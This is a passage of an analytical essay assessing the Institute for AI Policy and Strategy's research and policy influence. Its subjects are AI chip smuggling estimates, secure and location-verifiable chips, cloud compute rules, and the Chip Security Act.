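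Most of their advice was about preparation. A company that has not planned for withdrawing a model may hesitate to do it because customers depend on the model, so they recommended that developers set up a response team in advance and tell customers that access might change. They also wanted developers to keep control of access to their models.

That last recommendation reflects the main limit of the approach, which is that a developer can restrict a model running on its own computers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. This limit matters more than it did in 2023. At the end of 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote that highly capable Chinese models dominated open source. The framework is also based on analogy with other industries, not on trials with AI companies. Developers have their own commercial and security reasons to keep such controls, so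 their use would not show that IAPS had persuaded anyone.

### Counting smuggled chips

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) tried to estimate how many chips might get there anyway and discussed what the US government could do about it.

Grunewald and Aird had little direct evidence, so they worked out two scenarios for 2025. If smugglers used shell companies to place many small orders, a rough calculation gave 1,500 chips, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 190,000. If smugglers set up a few cloud companies as fronts and bought in bulk, it gave 14,000, with an interval from 900 to 210,000. After adjusting for what the scenarios left out, including a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks, Grunewald and Aird estimated 5,500 chips overall for 2025,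 with an interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. For this estimate, they assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would attempt large-scale smuggling and that the United States would add no specific countermeasures. For 2023 they expected the number to be in the hundreds.

Grunewald and Aird's central forecast was far too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch's covers several years and counts a chip more powerful than the H100 as more than one. But even if only a sixth of Epoch's figure were actual chips smuggled in 2025, that would be 110,000, or twenty times what Grunewald and Aird expected. Their interval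 included that number, but it was so wide that it excluded very little. Epoch is also not a complete outsider, because RP was its fiscal sponsor in 2023.

Grunewald had revised his own view by then. In June 2025, he and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, according to *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which worked with IAPS on the update.

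The policy advice has held up better than the forecast, since more smuggling strengthens the case for it. Grunewald and Aird were confident about two measures. The first was a registry of advanced chips. Exporters would report their sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would keep a central record of who owned the chips, which it could then inspect at random. The second was raising BIS's budget by about $50 million. They thought four other ideas deserved further study: stricter checks by exporters, licences for sales to certain third countries, a programme across several government agencies, and checks on buyers in Southeast Asia.

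The Times mentioned the report online, and the team gave briefings on it. RP told the tax authorities that the report and the team's forthcoming paper with CNAS had interested "senior US policymakers", but did not name them.

### Rules built into chips

A registry records who is supposed to have a chip, but someone still has to check that they have it. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a joint paper with CNAS, examined whether the hardware could do some of that checking. Onni Aarne of IAPS wrote it with Fist and Caleb Withers, and CNAS published it in January 2024, nine months after Open Philanthropy's grant for research on hardware security.

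The paper reviewed existing security features and considered how governments might use them. Many devices have a protected area that holds secret keys and checks software before it runs. Phones use such features to refuse unauthorised apps, and data centre operators use them to confirm remotely that nobody has tampered with a machine. Similar features on an AI chip could help enforce a licence, or let the chip's owner prove something about how they had used it without revealing private data.

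The paper described the idea as practical because much of the technology was already on sale, but it judged existing versions not secure enough. A phone's security mostly has to keep out thieves and hackers, while a smuggled chip would have to resist the person holding it, who would have plenty of time to defeat its protections and possibly a government's help. The paper therefore argued for more research and gradual adoption. The work behind it did not include building or testing a secure chip.

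In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (April 2024), Asher Brass and Aarne compared several ways of confirming where a chip is and judged delay-based schemes the most promising. In such a scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a fresh question, the chip answers using its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

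A chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so it can seem further away than it is, but not nearer. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be congested, and an offline chip does not reply at all. The method also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and uses it on another computer in a permitted country.

### The institute's work in 2025 and 2026

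In early 2025 the White House asked the public for proposals for a national AI Action Plan. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) contained dozens of recommendations under three goals: building trust in American AI, denying advanced computing to adversaries, and understanding new AI capabilities. Several came from the institute's research on chips. IAPS asked for a feasibility study of delay-based location verification, a trial chip registry within BIS, and a whistleblower programme that would use penalties from violators to encourage reports of export violations.

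IAPS wrote the submission for an administration that wanted American dominance in AI. It presented safety measures as ways to protect the US lead, and said that better information would help avoid unnecessary regulation. IAPS's older concerns still appeared in the submission, for example in a request for tests of whether AI models deceive people. But someone who read only this document could easily think IAPS was mainly worried about China.

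The submission also asked the government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company could still legally sell in China. The government did so the next month, according to CNAS (2025). But in December 2025, nine months after the submission, it announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee. The decision went against IAPS's advice on one of the most important questions in its field. IAPS opposed it, arguing that nobody could control who used the chips once they were in China.

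Its later work on cloud computing addressed a different gap. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country, and US export law does not clearly cover this. In March 2025, IAPS asked only for cloud providers to report on their dealings with Chinese customers. *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework* later recommended that BIS issue a rule on such rentals and proposed a framework for tightening policy in stages. One of the institute's two featured policy memos, *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, goes further and recommends prohibiting remote access to controlled chips. The other, *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, covers the most powerful AI systems throughout their life cycle.

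*Differential Automation* is closer to the team's original concerns. As AI systems do more research themselves, safety could fall behind if companies use them mainly to make more capable AI. In *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, IAPS proposes ensuring that enough of this automated research goes to security-critical work. That leaves the hard question of who would decide how much is enough and how anyone would check.

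The fellowship is harder to judge by publications, because its purpose is to bring people into the field. IAPS received more than 5,600 applications for its 2025 cohort of 29, so it accepted about one applicant in 190. The number of applications is evidence of demand, but not of how much the programme helped the fellows. With selection that strict, many of them would probably have found good jobs anyway. A fair test would compare their later careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

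### The Chip Security Act

IAPS's strongest claim of influence is about location verification. In its review of 2025, IAPS wrote that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on the subject and that America's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations.

The order of events is consistent with the institute's work having had some influence. Brass and Aarne published their paper in April 2024, and at least one later technical design for a delay-based system builds on it. IAPS sent its submission to the White House in March 2025. Two months later, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, were leading a bill that would require security measures to detect smuggled chips.

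But the bill differed from what IAPS had asked for. In March 2025 IAPS wanted a study of whether location verification would work, while the bill's sponsors were ready to legislate. The sponsors also avoided Brass and Aarne's more controversial suggestion that regulators might eventually lock chips remotely if they were in restricted places. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch". IAPS may still have influenced the bill, since lawmakers often use only part of a proposal, but these differences suggest that other people shaped it too.

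IAPS's influence on the Action Plan is even harder to trace. IAPS said in its submission that the government could reuse the contents without attribution, so the absence of a credit would mean little. Confirmation from a sponsor or official that the research had changed the text would be much better evidence than the institute's own account.

Many others wanted the same thing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips went after export. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill in *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls*, as did FDD Action (2026), which saw it as part of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. CNAS, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had published the earlier research on chips with IAPS.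 Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting more than one of the groups that developed the idea, which makes its influence somewhat more plausible than that of any one grantee. But FDD Action's support suggests that the bill appealed to people who cared about China whether or not they worried about AI safety.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The case had given the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg reported a voice vote, but the bill record on wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*, shows a 42–0 vote.

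The chip industry objected on technical and commercial grounds. Nvidia said it wanted no "backdoors", kill switches or spyware in its products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But his account is easier to believe because Nvidia had announced its own chip-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025.

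Some criticism came from outside the industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that a draft of the bill did not specify what would happen if someone broke into the protected part of a chip or faked its signals. It also warned that badly designed controls could reduce foreign trust in American technology. This is a version of Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, because if that loss of trust led buyers to Chinese chips, a successful campaign for tracking could weaken the export controls it was meant to support. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later assessed the method's viability and cost in *Tracking AI Chips*. By then, location verification had become a key proposal for enforcing export controls. Both papers assess the policy rather than IAPS's contribution to it,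 and Open Philanthropy's grant pages contain no assessment at all.

Nvidia has come closest so far to adopting the proposal. At the end of November 2026, it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips were (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Pressure from Congress is more likely to have prompted the new policy than a 2024 research paper, though the paper may have helped create that pressure.

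On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The measure was close to becoming law on 4 December, but Congress had not yet passed it. Its passage may not lead to delay-based verification, because the Commerce Department could, as Faisal describes the bill, require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The second sounds more like the registry that Grunewald and Aird proposed in 2023.

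IAPS makes a similar claim about the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations. The bill closely resembles the whistleblower programme in IAPS's March 2025 submission. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026), but it still needed House approval.
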